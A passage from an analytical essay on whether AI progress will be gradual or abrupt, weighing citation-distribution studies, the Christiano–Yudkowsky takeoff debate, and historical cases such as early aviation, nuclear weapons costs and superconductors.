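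He took the claim that fields hardly differ from a review in the journal *Science*, Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues' *Science of science* (2018). The finding goes back to Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), who in *Universality of citation distributions* compared 14 fields, from agricultural economics to tropical medicine. Most of their papers appeared in 1999, and for three fields they added papers from 1990 and 2004. Raw citation counts differ enormously between fields. The average paper in developmental biology had about 39 citations, and the average paper in aerospace engineering had fewer than six. So they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year:

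relative citations = citations ÷ average citations in the same field and year

Measured this way, the fields fell on nearly the same curve. It was close to a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of relative citations followed a bell curve, with a variance of 1.3. On this curve, the median paper has about half the average number of citations. The top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations, and the top 10% receive about 44%.

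Hanson describes citations as "not that lumpy" because the most-cited papers have a fairly small share of the total. But the top 1% of papers have nearly as many citations as the bottom half, which has about 13%. His description is more convincing for single papers in a large field. On the same curve, the most-cited of 1,000 papers would typically have around 2% of the citations, and the most-cited of 100,000 would have less than 0.1%.

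When Radicchi and colleagues fitted each field separately, the variance ranged from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anaesthesiology, which means the top 1% of papers received between 9% and 16% of citations. Most of the differences between fields were within the margin of error. The sample had only one computing category, cybernetics, with 704 papers, and none for machine learning.

A much larger test was less favourable. In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) counted the papers in each of 184 fields with more than 2.36 times the average number of citations. If all fields shared one curve, about 10% of the papers in every field should pass that mark, but only 7% did in crystallography and 13.3% did in aerospace engineering. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, when chance alone would have produced about 13. The same fields tended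 to deviate in 1994 and in 1999, so most of this variation was not noise. Waltman and colleagues concluded that many fields are fairly similar but that a universal curve is "not warranted".

Part of the disagreement comes from whether to count papers that nobody cites. Radicchi and colleagues left them out, and when Waltman and colleagues did the same, only 23 of 176 fields deviated by that much, compared with an expected 14. Including them suits Hanson's purpose better, because projects that lead nowhere are part of what makes research lumpy. About two thirds of the papers in aerospace engineering had no citations.

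The exact shape of the curve is also in dispute. *Statistical validation of a global model for the distribution of the ultimate number of citations...* (Stringer, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2010) found that only 30 of 2,184 journals clearly departed from a lognormal. Thelwall fitted 23 subject categories in *Are the discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions plausible for citation data?* and found that the lognormal failed a standard test in most of them. This matters little for Hanson's argument, which needs fields to have a similar spread but doesn't depend on a particular formula.

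### Is machine learning an exception?

The evidence closest to Hanson's test is mixed. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) examined citations five years after publication and found a skewed distribution resembling a lognormal. Seven papers had more than 1,000 citations, and one of them had 5,229. This is roughly what Hanson would expect, but the papers were about computer systems rather than machine learning.

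*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that a few papers dominate machine learning and computer vision. The 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the design behind today's language models, had over 20,000 citations, while the most-cited paper in research on the web and information retrieval had around 150. But these are raw counts, and Hanson's test requires citations relative to the average. Machine learning is a huge and fashionable field, so its top papers would collect more citations than those of a small field even if both fields were equally lumpy.

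*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which compares AI papers with other papers across several sciences, does show a deviation. In every field studied, citations were more concentrated among the AI papers, and the top 20% of AI papers received about 80% of all citations to AI papers. On the lognormal curve of 2008, the top 20% would have about 62%. Uncited papers could explain some of that gap. If three in ten papers had no citations and the rest followed the 2008 curve, the top 20% would have about 72%. The study also covers the use of AI by scientists in other fields, such as biologists, which differs from research on machine learning itself. The result is still weak evidence against Hanson's expectation.

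Hanson suggested that even a hypothesis about only the last five years of machine learning could be checked. That would be a cleaner test, but Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more when papers have had only three years to collect citations than when they have had ten. If recent machine learning papers looked unusual, it would be hard to tell whether the research was lumpy or the papers had had too little time to be cited.

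### Citations, attention and the size of an advance

Even a perfect match between fields would support Hanson only if citations reflect the size of advances. The common curve may have more to do with how people pay attention. Néda, Varga and Biró (2017), in *Science and Facebook*, found that shares of Facebook posts follow the same curve as scientific citations once both are divided by their averages. They explain both with a model in which things that are already popular attract more attention. Facebook posts aren't advances, so the curve can evidently arise without any particular distribution of advances.

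*Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* also reports a common lognormal curve when papers are grouped by institution instead of subject, although its spread is somewhat wider than the one Radicchi and colleagues found. A later paper, also called *Universality of citation distributions*, gives an explanation that suits Hanson's argument better. It separates a paper's "fitness", which for most papers is fixed at publication, from how news of the paper spreads. Fitness had nearly the same distribution across physics, economics and mathematics, while the spreading differed. But fitness in this model is whatever makes people cite a paper, so it isn't an independent measure of how much the paper advanced its field.

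Hanson noticed another way the test could fail. Researchers may cite the best work in their field heavily whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest. Citations would then depend on an advance's rank rather than its size, and all fields would look alike however lumpy their progress was. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence before believing it. He also suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant, and asked whether patent value was more unequally distributed in computing than in other fields.

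Some readers of Hanson's post objected that the most important research may be secret. Companies and armed forces have good reasons not to publish their biggest advances, and nearly all citations come from universities, which could explain why the fields look so similar. Hanson answered that the people who saw lumpy progress in machine learning were pointing to published results. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero, but it doesn't help much with the case that most worries people who fear a sudden takeoff, in which a future project keeps its main discovery secret.

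Dividing by a field's average also removes any difference in how much the fields matter economically. Two fields can have identical curves even if a typical advance in one is worth a thousand times as much as in the other. Radicchi and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own measure, relative citations. It ranks an aerospace paper with 20 citations above a developmental biology paper with 100, but they stressed that this doesn't make the aerospace paper more important to science or society.

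Another reader raised the case of the first atomic bomb. It required many small improvements, and the yield of a nuclear explosive stayed at zero until the last of them was in place, then rose to about 20 kilotons. The yield would still have jumped even if citations had been spread over hundreds of modest papers. Hanson thinks that needing many small supporting ideas usually makes progress smoother, because even a great insight has to wait for them. That is true of a locomotive, which runs a little better with each improvement. But when a technology doesn't work until every part is in place, needing many small ideas leads to a long period without visible results, followed by a sudden jump.

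## Why heavy investment might make progress smooth

A record of small steps is more useful to a forecaster who knows what caused them. Bensinger objects that each technology works in its own way. Shah replies that if discoveries with an immediate large effect have been rare across many fields, there is probably a common reason, and he expects it to keep operating even though he can't name it. But until someone identifies that reason, it is hard to check whether it applies to a new field.

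Christiano suggests investment as a possible explanation for smooth progress. When people expect a technology to be very valuable, many of them work on it and make small improvements as they find them. This leaves no large stock of unused improvements for one project to introduce all at once.

### Two claims about work and reward

In September 2021, Christiano split this argument into two beliefs. The first is that useful things generally take a lot of work, which he regards as a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that larger returns draw more people, which he regards as slightly less certain. Either belief alone makes it unlikely that a few people with a clever idea will transform the world. If an idea takes a lot of work, a few people can't finish it, and if the reward is large, somebody else has probably already tried it.

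A long development effort makes progress smooth only if it produces useful results along the way. Yudkowsky agrees that inventions often take much work, and says he and Christiano don't differ on this. As he reads the argument, it also requires that the decisive project cost something like $100 billion, that several parties invest $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion buy a good share of the benefit. He thinks a project might instead need 20 or 200 people and have no predecessor that could do much of the same job. He adds that core research teams often gain little from growing beyond about 50 people, which would limit what money can buy.

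Large returns attract investment in time only if investors see them coming, and Yudkowsky doubts that they reliably do. During his debate with Christiano, share prices were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, which he had read about several weeks earlier. He saw little reason to trust firms to invest in early AI on time if traders in a huge, open market react so late. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande. The episode is weak evidence either way, because Christiano's argument still holds if investors are months late, and fails only if they still haven't invested when the decisive version of the technology arrives.

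Yudkowsky also questioned whether large rewards produce close competitors. He said that Steve Jobs could offer almost unlimited money and still did not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple. If nobody among billions of people with nearly the same brain design came close to Jobs, the leading AI project might not have a close competitor either, since there are far fewer AI projects than people. When Richard Ngo, an AI researcher in the discussion, asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was relying on what an acquaintance had told him. Ngo added that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Christiano thought the example was beside the point because he was predicting how technologies improve and could rely on the record of other technologies. Batteries, for example, still get slightly better every year even though people's talents can vary enormously.

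### What a crowd does to a jump

Crowded fields look smooth partly because researchers measure jumps in years of past progress. An invention that doubles performance equals 35 years of progress in a field that improves by 2% a year, but only about two years in a field that improves by 40%. This supports the gradualist forecast only if years of progress are the right measure. A project that doubles its performance overnight is twice as good as its rivals in either field, although the rivals catch up sooner in the faster field.

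Christiano needs the stronger claim that when many people work in a field, they leave fewer large gains to be found. One commenter on the debate proposed describing a field by two properties, the lumpiness of its available discoveries and the total effort going into finding them. More effort makes progress smoother, but if the discoveries are lumpy enough, progress could be abrupt even with tens of trillions of dollars invested. Like Hanson, the commenter expected practical details to support the gradualist view, because luck in solving many small problems tends to average out.

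A critic in the thread replied that causation may run the other way. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts a large workforce because ordinary researchers can make progress and earn money from it, while a field with only a few large improvements attracts fewer people because most can't contribute. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly even if the number of researchers had no effect on smoothness, and investing heavily in a field with a few large improvements would make them arrive sooner without making them smaller.

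This is a serious difficulty, because the historical pattern would look the same under either account. Telling them apart would require studying fields that were funded for reasons unrelated to how easy they were to improve, such as war or national prestige, and nobody in the exchange offered a survey of those. The critic's account still provides some reassurance about the short run, since a large workforce is evidence that small improvements are available now. It is much weaker evidence about whether a large improvement will become available later.

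### The Wright brothers

Christiano and Yudkowsky both cite the first aeroplane as evidence for their own side. On 17 December 1903, Orville Wright flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. Nearly two years later, an improved machine stayed up for over half an hour. The speeds below are averages over each flight, and those for the Atlantic crossings come from AI Impacts.

| Year | Flight | Speed |
|---|---|---|
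| 1903 | Longest flight of the first day, 852 feet | 10 mph |
| 1905 | Improved Wright machine, about 24 miles | 37 mph |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic crossing, by a converted bomber | 122 mph |
| 1938 | Atlantic crossing by a Focke-Wulf Condor airliner | 200 mph |
| 1945 | Atlantic crossing by a Lockheed Constellation | 331 mph |

Airlines began regular passenger flights across the Atlantic only in 1939, and ships carried most of the passengers until the late 1950s.

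Christiano links the small number of competitors to the weakness of the prototype. A machine that could carry one person 852 feet had almost no commercial value, so few people tried to build one. By the time aeroplanes mattered, a large industry was building them, and no single workshop could have got far ahead of it. He describes this as a general pattern in which an innovation becomes an industry as it grows.

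Bensinger suggested that the brothers may instead have known something important that others did not, and would have had little competition even if the prize had been large. The history gives this some support. The US Army turned down their offer in 1905, saying it would take no further action until somebody produced a machine that could fly level with a person on board, which the brothers had done almost two years earlier. The Army had already put $50,000 into a rival design by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution, but the machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. The brothers spent around $1,000. So at least one rich buyer wanted an aeroplane but did not believe that the Wrights had a working one.

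That weakens the claim that a valuable prize will always draw enough competent rivals, but not the claim that the work takes a long time. Nobody could have conquered anything with the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane, however well they kept their secret, and a useful airliner took decades more work by other people.

The 1919 crossing is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. Governments had bought aircraft by the tens of thousands during the First World War, so aviation was no longer a hobby. Yet AI Impacts puts this flight 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. A gradualist can answer that aircraft speeds had been rising steadily, and that the jump appeared when an aircraft first managed a route that only ships had crossed. A gradualist can also point out that the crossing was a feat of endurance with little immediate use. Both answers are reasonable,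 but the flight still shows that heavy investment in a technology doesn't prevent a jump when it enters a new use.

### Where past jumps have appeared

If investment makes progress smooth, jumps should be rarer in the things people are paying for. A company could raise its profits enormously in a month if its owner had ignored profit for years, but not if it had always pursued profit. Similarly, an engineer can abruptly change a product feature that nobody has been trying hard to improve. The *Great Eastern* showed that somebody willing to lose money could build a ship six times larger than any other, but building one that carried cargo six times more cheaply would have been harder.

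AI Impacts distinguished several types of metric, which allow a rough test. They include product features, such as ship size; performance measures, which come closer to a product's purpose; and technical features, which are basic physical quantities such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

| Type of metric | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
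| Product features | 16 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 50% | 38% |
| Performance measures | 6 | 33% | 0% |

The other eight trends were of rarer types, and one of them had a large jump. These counts include jumps that the researchers did not consider robust.

This is the order Christiano's theory predicts. If the 14 trends with large jumps were scattered at random among these 30, there would be only about a 1.3% chance that none of them fell among the six performance measures. But that calculation treats the trends as independent, and four of them measure the height of tall structures in different ways, with the same monuments often setting the records. Counting those four as one raises the chance to nearly 3%.

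The count of zero is also less certain than it looks. For one performance measure, the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, AI Impacts reports that innovations of 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of more than a thousand years, but suspects that these apparent jumps merely reflect ignorance about such early machines. The count of zero must leave them out. That may well be right, but with only six trends, one such decision matters a great deal. If the cotton trend counted as having a large jump, the count would be one in six, and chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the theory about 8% of the time.

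Even a firm result could have an explanation other than investment. A measure of overall performance combines many features, so a sudden gain in one feature changes the overall measure less than it changes that feature. Overall performance would then be smoother than its parts at any level of investment. A better test would compare similar metrics across fields with different amounts of funding, but the breakdown contains no funding figures.

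### Ideas that nobody has noticed

The investor Peter Thiel calls an important truth a "secret" if few people know it and it gives them an advantage. Secrets are a problem for the investment argument because a large reward can't attract people to an opportunity they don't know exists. Bensinger compares Christiano's reasoning to a belief in efficient markets. He says investors can infer from a perfectly efficient market that no well-known bargain is left, but they can't learn about undiscovered physics from it. His example of a secret project is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles worked on alone for seven years. Bensinger argues that someone could have built an atomic bomb that way if the physics had allowed one person to do it.

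Christiano accepts that secrets exist, but thinks a cheap and powerful one is less likely to remain undiscovered as more people search an area. Suppose each team has a 0.1% chance of finding such an idea in any year. Ten teams working for ten years will miss it about 90% of the time. A thousand teams will miss it less than 0.01% of the time in the same period, so if they have found nothing, the idea probably doesn't exist.

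But this works only if the teams search in different places. If 990 of the thousand share an assumption that rules the idea out, only ten are looking for it, and the chance of missing it is back to 90%. Researchers in a fashionable field read the same papers and often copy the same successful methods, so a thousand teams may amount to far fewer independent searches. Progress also still jumps when somebody finds the idea. Having more teams makes that jump likely to come sooner, perhaps soon after the money arrives, and leaves the field smoother afterwards. Christiano made this kind of prediction in 2021, when he said that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew.

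Bensinger's complaint was mainly about confidence. He said he would understand somebody who gave a world like Yudkowsky's a 25% chance, but he was puzzled by the step from "machine learning is a fairly efficient field" to a figure like 5%. Christiano gave such a world a 10 to 20% chance, which is between these figures, so this part of the dispute is narrower than its tone suggests.

### How large is the field?

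The critic who questioned the effect of crowds also asked what counts as one field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Software is crowded, but a small startup may beat large companies by solving a problem that almost nobody else was working on. If a small group achieved a sudden breakthrough in AI with a new technique, a defender of the theory could say that the technique had been an uncrowded field. The theory would then fit any outcome, and it would predict nothing until somebody defined the boundaries of a field.

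One reply was that boundaries matter less than this suggests, because progress should be smoother in a broad field than in a narrow one, as the sudden gains and quiet years of the narrow fields within it average out. The critic found this helpful but asked how to average them. Some inventions have vastly more effect than others, so an average weighted by effect can still be jumpy.

Christiano answered by comparing technologies by the task they perform rather than the method they use. He would be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing something that people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He accepts that this happens sometimes, but thinks it accounts for a minority of progress. New methods usually start out worse than the old ones, and in important areas people notice and fund them well before they catch up. He gave digital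 computers, solar power and early cars as examples, though he said he didn't know the history of cars well.

Suppose an established technology scores 100 and improves by 5% a year, while a newcomer scores 10 and improves by 50%. The newcomer takes the lead during the seventh year, and the best available score then rises ten times as fast as before. But each yearly record arrives at most about seven years earlier than the previous record and the old growth rate would have predicted, so a researcher using AI Impacts' method would report no discontinuity. People who had followed only the leader would have had no warning of the change, although the newcomer's progress would have been visible for years.

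This makes the theory testable but weakens its prediction. As the critic pointed out, a new method that appears tomorrow may need years to mature, so we can predict next year fairly well but not the next decade. Christiano largely agreed. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look quite different within 20 years, but unlikely to within five.

They still differed about when a method becomes important. The critic argued that software has a shorter path from idea to working product than most engineering, because existing computers handle so many of the details. Much of the remaining work goes into making a program pleasant to use and compatible with other programs, and a dangerous AI might not need to be either. If so, the period in which a new method is visible but still harmless could be short, even though its commercial success is years away.

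### Precursors that do almost nothing

Christiano's argument assumes that a slightly worse version of a technology is almost as useful. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses the technology with its effects. An earlier system may have 95% of a later one's technology but less than 10% of its effect. If an invention needs 20 insights, a machine built with 19 of them may not work at all. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He also says the Wrights' earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

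His example is a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he considers almost worthless economically. If a journey involves 100 situations that could each go wrong, such a car completes only 37% of its journeys without help, so someone has to sit at the wheel on all of them. At 99.99% it completes 99%. Most of the value therefore comes with the last gains in reliability, when an owner can begin to think about removing the driver.

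Going from 99% to 99.99% still means cutting failures a hundredfold, which may take engineers many years. The car's failure rate can fall smoothly while its value stays near zero and then shoots up. Investors who can see the failure rate may fund several companies throughout that time, without waiting for a useful product. The effect on the world would then be sudden, but no company would have to be far ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens the forecast of a gradual effect more than the forecast that many projects will advance together.

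How much warning a precursor gives depends on how long it appears before its successor. Yudkowsky remarks that a nuclear reactor just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction existed about an hour before one that could sustain it. He and Christiano both accept that an AI able to make itself vastly superhuman in two years will come before one that could do so in two hours, but they disagree about whether the slower one will appear more than two years earlier. If it appears only six months earlier, the faster one will overtake it before it has got very far.

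Christiano thinks such short intervals are rare in technologies that matter, and he asked Yudkowsky for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of an invention with that kind of sudden impact. Yudkowsky answered that he could as easily point to the Wrights' aeroplane. The aeroplane crossed a sharp threshold as the first machine that could fly under power with a person on board, but for years after 1903 it had very little impact, which is what Christiano had asked about.

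## Nuclear explosives and superconductors: jumps from new physics

Nuclear weapons, the one example Christiano excluded in advance, are the strongest historical case against gradual progress, because the first one, tested in 1945, was far more powerful than any earlier explosive. It is less clear that they suddenly made destruction cheaper or gave their owner a lasting advantage over other countries.

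### Why no weak version came first

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, the reaction dies out after about ten splits. If each causes two, the number doubles at every step, and after some 80 doublings about a kilogram of uranium has split. This takes around a millionth of a second.

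In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to sustain itself. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of them escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which each split causes exactly one more. For a bare ball of plutonium it is about 10 kilograms, though the Nagasaki bomb needed only about six because conventional explosives squeezed the metal to a higher density. This is a threshold effect, in which a process yields almost nothing below some limit and a great deal above it.

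The threshold mattered so much because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT has 4.6 megajoules, petrol has 44, and compressed hydrogen, the highest chemical entry, has 142. The lowest nuclear entry, the decay of tritium, releases over 580,000, and splitting a whole kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million. Her list has nothing between hydrogen and tritium, which differ by a factor of 4,000.

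Grace points out that a gap like this doesn't have to cause a jump. Jet cars could go much faster than piston cars, but the first ones to beat them were only slightly faster. Nuclear weapons could have begun the same way, as bombs that wasted so much of their fuel that they were hardly better than TNT. She argues that the critical mass ruled this out. Even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and worked on them a little every year, they would still have gone straight from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

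A commenter on her post replied that weak nuclear bombs are possible. If the plutonium comes from an ordinary power reactor, the chain reaction may start too early and blow the bomb apart before it releases the energy of even 1,000 tons of TNT. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with a yield of about 10 tons. The commenter suggested that nobody built a weak bomb first because uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce and a full-sized bomb was not much harder to make.

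The objection is correct about total yield, but it is weaker against Grace's claim about yield per kilogram. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was some 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes, and Malik's *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Explosions* gives its yield as 21 kilotons. If it had misfired and released only 100 tons, it would still have been about 20 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT.

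### Seven thousand years of progress

The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT, while no earlier explosive had been three times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend. The energy in a kilogram of the best explosive had risen by only about 0.1% a year since medieval gunpowder, so doubling it would have equalled about 600 years of progress. A hypothetical misfire with a yield of only 100 tons would still have been around 2,000 years early.

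AI Impacts gets more than 3,000 years if it draws the trend in other ways. Its main figure is probably a little low, because it divides a nuclear weapon's yield by the weight of the whole bomb but a conventional weapon's yield by the weight of the explosive filling alone.

The first nuclear bombs were weak compared with what nuclear fuel can do. The Nagasaki bomb released about one four-thousandth of the energy in its own weight of uranium, which fits the gradualist expectation that first versions work badly. But nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that even a poor nuclear weapon was thousands of times more powerful, by weight, than any earlier explosive.

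### The price of an explosion

For a country that wants cheap explosive power, the cost of a bomb matters more than its weight, so AI Impacts also estimated the cost of a ton of explosive energy. For atomic bombs, it distinguished the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist, from the average cost, which includes a share of what the factories and research cost.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
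|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average cost | $111,000 |

On these figures, an early atomic bomb was thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but also thousands of times as expensive. AI Impacts concludes, on evidence it calls weak, that nuclear weapons did not clearly improve cost-effectiveness. It could not calculate how many years of earlier progress a jump would equal, because it had no long series of earlier prices.

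The marginal cost comes from an anecdote. Before the flight to Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew how much the bomb cost. Sweeney said about $25 million, and the admiral told him to make sure they got their money's worth. AI Impacts converted that figure to $335 million in 2014 dollars and divided it by 20,000 tons.

The average cost is $20 billion divided by the combined yield of the nine bombs built by mid-1946. But the $20 billion figure, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, is in 1996 dollars. AI Impacts also quotes an estimate of $26 billion in 2014 dollars, which would raise the average to about $144,000 per ton.

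J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, soon expected the cost of each one to fall to around $1 million with the existing factories and methods. That would be about $670 per ton in 2014 dollars, or one sixteenth of the price of TNT. AI Impacts' very rough figure for weapons that the United States planned in 2013 is $400 per ton. So the price of explosive energy probably fell a lot, but only after the government had paid for the factories.

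### The price of destroying a city

The table compares a finished atomic bomb with explosive that still has to be put into casings and flown to the target. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, acknowledges this problem. She usually expects progress to look smoother as a measure gets closer to what people care about, but she thought it might look less smooth here, since one plane can carry an atomic bomb while the equivalent in small bombs needs many planes and crews.

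Oppenheimer made the same comparison for a Senate committee in December 1945. In testimony that the bookseller Ptak (2019) reprints, he cited a figure of $10 a pound for delivering explosive to the enemy, which he wouldn't vouch for but thought reasonable. TNT cost 44 cents a pound in the prices AI Impacts used, so the explosive was a small part of the cost. At $10 a pound, delivering 20,000 tons would have cost $400 million.

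Using 20,000 tons for the comparison flatters the bomb, however, because a single huge explosion wastes much of its energy on places it has already destroyed. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the damaged area grows with the cube root squared:

area ∝ energy^(2/3)

By this rule, one 20,000-ton explosion damages about the same area as 740 well-spaced one-ton bombs. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) gives a similar figure of 800 to 900 tons.

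Real raids need more than that, because many bombs miss. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in its summary report of July 1946 that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of bombs, mostly incendiaries but including 500 tons of fragmentation bombs for killing people. At Oppenheimer's $10 a pound, such a raid would have cost $42 million.

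The table below uses these estimates and three possible costs for the bomb: Oppenheimer's forecast, Sweeney's answer, and roughly $210 million, which is the project's $1.9 billion divided among nine bombs. All figures are in dollars of the time and exclude the cost of flying the atomic bomb to its target.

| Task | Cost with ordinary bombs | If an atomic bomb costs $1 million | If it costs $25 million | If it costs $210 million |
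|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver 20,000 tons of explosive energy | $400 million | 400 times cheaper | 16 times cheaper | 2 times cheaper |
| Match the destruction at Hiroshima | $42 million | 42 times cheaper | 1.7 times cheaper | 5 times dearer |

Oppenheimer told the senators that atomic weapons were more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage and 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same area. He said he couldn't give the cost of a bomb, both because it was secret and because he didn't know it. His ratio for tonnage implies a bomb costing less than $4 million, so he can't have included much of the cost of the factories.

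Destruction per dollar is a better measure than energy per dollar, but it still leaves unclear whether the price changed abruptly in 1945. For a government that had yet to build the factories, the first few bombs were an expensive way to destroy cities. Once the factories existed, each further bomb was anywhere from slightly to enormously cheaper than a conventional raid.

### One aircraft instead of 220

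American bombers were already destroying Japanese cities without atomic bombs. The Survey's companion report, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), compares the two atomic attacks with the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 and with the average of 93 raids on cities.

| Attack | Planes | Square miles destroyed | Killed and missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | 1 | 4.7 | 70,000–80,000 |
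| Nagasaki | 1 | 1.8 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | 279 | 15.8 | 83,600 |
| Average of 93 raids | 173 | 1.8 | 1,850 |

The atomic bomb did not set a record for area destroyed in one attack. Nagasaki, where hills shielded part of the city, lost as much area as the average target of an ordinary raid. But the Hiroshima attack destroyed more than 80 times as much area per plane as the Tokyo raid, and about 450 times as much as the average ordinary raid.

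There were also very few atomic bombs. By the Survey's estimates, the two dropped on Japan had the effect of 3,300 tons of conventional bombs. Allied aircraft had dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July, and planners intended to reach 115,000 tons a month. The two atomic bombs therefore added the equivalent of about 8% to July's conventional bombing.

The advantage of using a single plane was greater than these totals suggest. Some Air Force officers played down the bomb by saying that two days of routine raids would have done the same damage to Hiroshima. A critic answered that those raids would need 500 or more bombers, which could destroy 500 Hiroshimas in the same time if they carried atomic bombs. Time's *World War III Preview* reports that General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the Army Air Forces, thought B-29s with atomic bombs could have done all their damage to Japan in a single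 day, with $200 million worth of bombs. The 147,000 tons that B-29s dropped on Japan would have cost nearly $3 billion at $10 a pound.

The strategist Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, thought the atomic bomb mainly changed how fast destruction could happen. TNT and incendiaries could already destroy a city, but atomic bombs could do years of destruction in days. They also made surprise easier. At Hiroshima, people had not taken shelter because the authorities had sounded the all-clear after seeing so few planes approaching.

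Arnold's one-day campaign required a stockpile that nobody had in 1945. The bomb changed single missions immediately, but it could change a whole war only after factories had produced bombs in large numbers.

### Why the cost may have stayed near the old one

If an atomic bomb in 1945 cost about as much as the TNT it replaced, that is strange, because no obvious law connects the prices of plutonium and TNT. Grace considered several explanations and warned that they were speculative.

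One argument is that people start projects as soon as they become worthwhile. If the cost of every project falls a little each year, a project that would be a great bargain this year was already a good one last year, and somebody would have done it then. New technologies might still be suddenly powerful, but only if they were also very expensive. As Grace says, this doesn't fit the history. Few physicists thought atomic bombs were possible before about 1939, so nobody had already considered them and decided they cost too much. The United States committed a large sum almost as soon as it took the idea seriously.

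Another possible explanation is that the qualities people care about most improve in small steps, so cost would improve more smoothly than weight. The bomb gives this some support, because the clear jump was in weight. But a search for small improvements to chemical explosives can't explain why the first nuclear explosives happened to cost about the same.

Grace also asked why the project was so large. A nuclear weapon has to be powerful to work at all, so the government could not buy a small, cheap one first. Similarly, people who would prefer a tube of toothpaste will buy a bucket if that is all the shop sells. This could explain much of the spending, which totaled roughly 1% of America's 1943 output over several years, but it doesn't explain why the resulting price per ton was ordinary.

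Grace attributes the price to haste. Atomic bombs may have been naturally cheap for their power, and the United States may have spent the savings on getting them sooner, until they were no better value than older weapons. Brookings' cost breakdown is consistent with this. About half the money went on three methods of enriching uranium, which engineers pursued at the same time, and only 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos. Grace adds that other countries later built bombs for much less. Still, the explanation works only if officials weighed the bomb against the cost of ordinary raids, or behaved as if they had. They could hardly have done so precisely in 1942, when nobody knew what a bomb would cost or how many there would be.

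Coincidence remains possible, and Grace thinks at least one coincidence is unavoidable, because physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history and neither event seems to have caused the other. The war made governments willing to pay for almost any weapon, so the bomb was built sooner and cost more.

There may not be much to explain, however. The estimates range from slightly more than the price of TNT to more than ten times that price, and the lowest comes from a pilot's remark. They rule out a 4,500-fold fall in price to match the gain in power. That helps gradualists who claim only that cost changes more smoothly than physical performance, but it doesn't show that some force kept the cost near its old level.

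### A higher temperature and a small market

High-temperature superconductors were a large physical jump but had much less effect on the world. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, had to be cooled to about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose slowly to a little under 30 kelvin, which seemed to be the limit under the accepted theory.

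In 1986 a ceramic containing copper and oxygen superconducted at 35 kelvin. A year later another, known as YBCO after its main elements, superconducted at 93 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts YBCO as a jump of 140 years' progress. It also reports that the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

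That average combines a burst of progress with a long pause. It runs to 2015, when hydrogen sulphide held the record under more than a million atmospheres of pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record passed 130 kelvin by 1993. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that it then stood for more than 30 years before researchers broke it. Someone extrapolating the trend from 1986 to 1993 would have expected room-temperature superconductors by about 2005.

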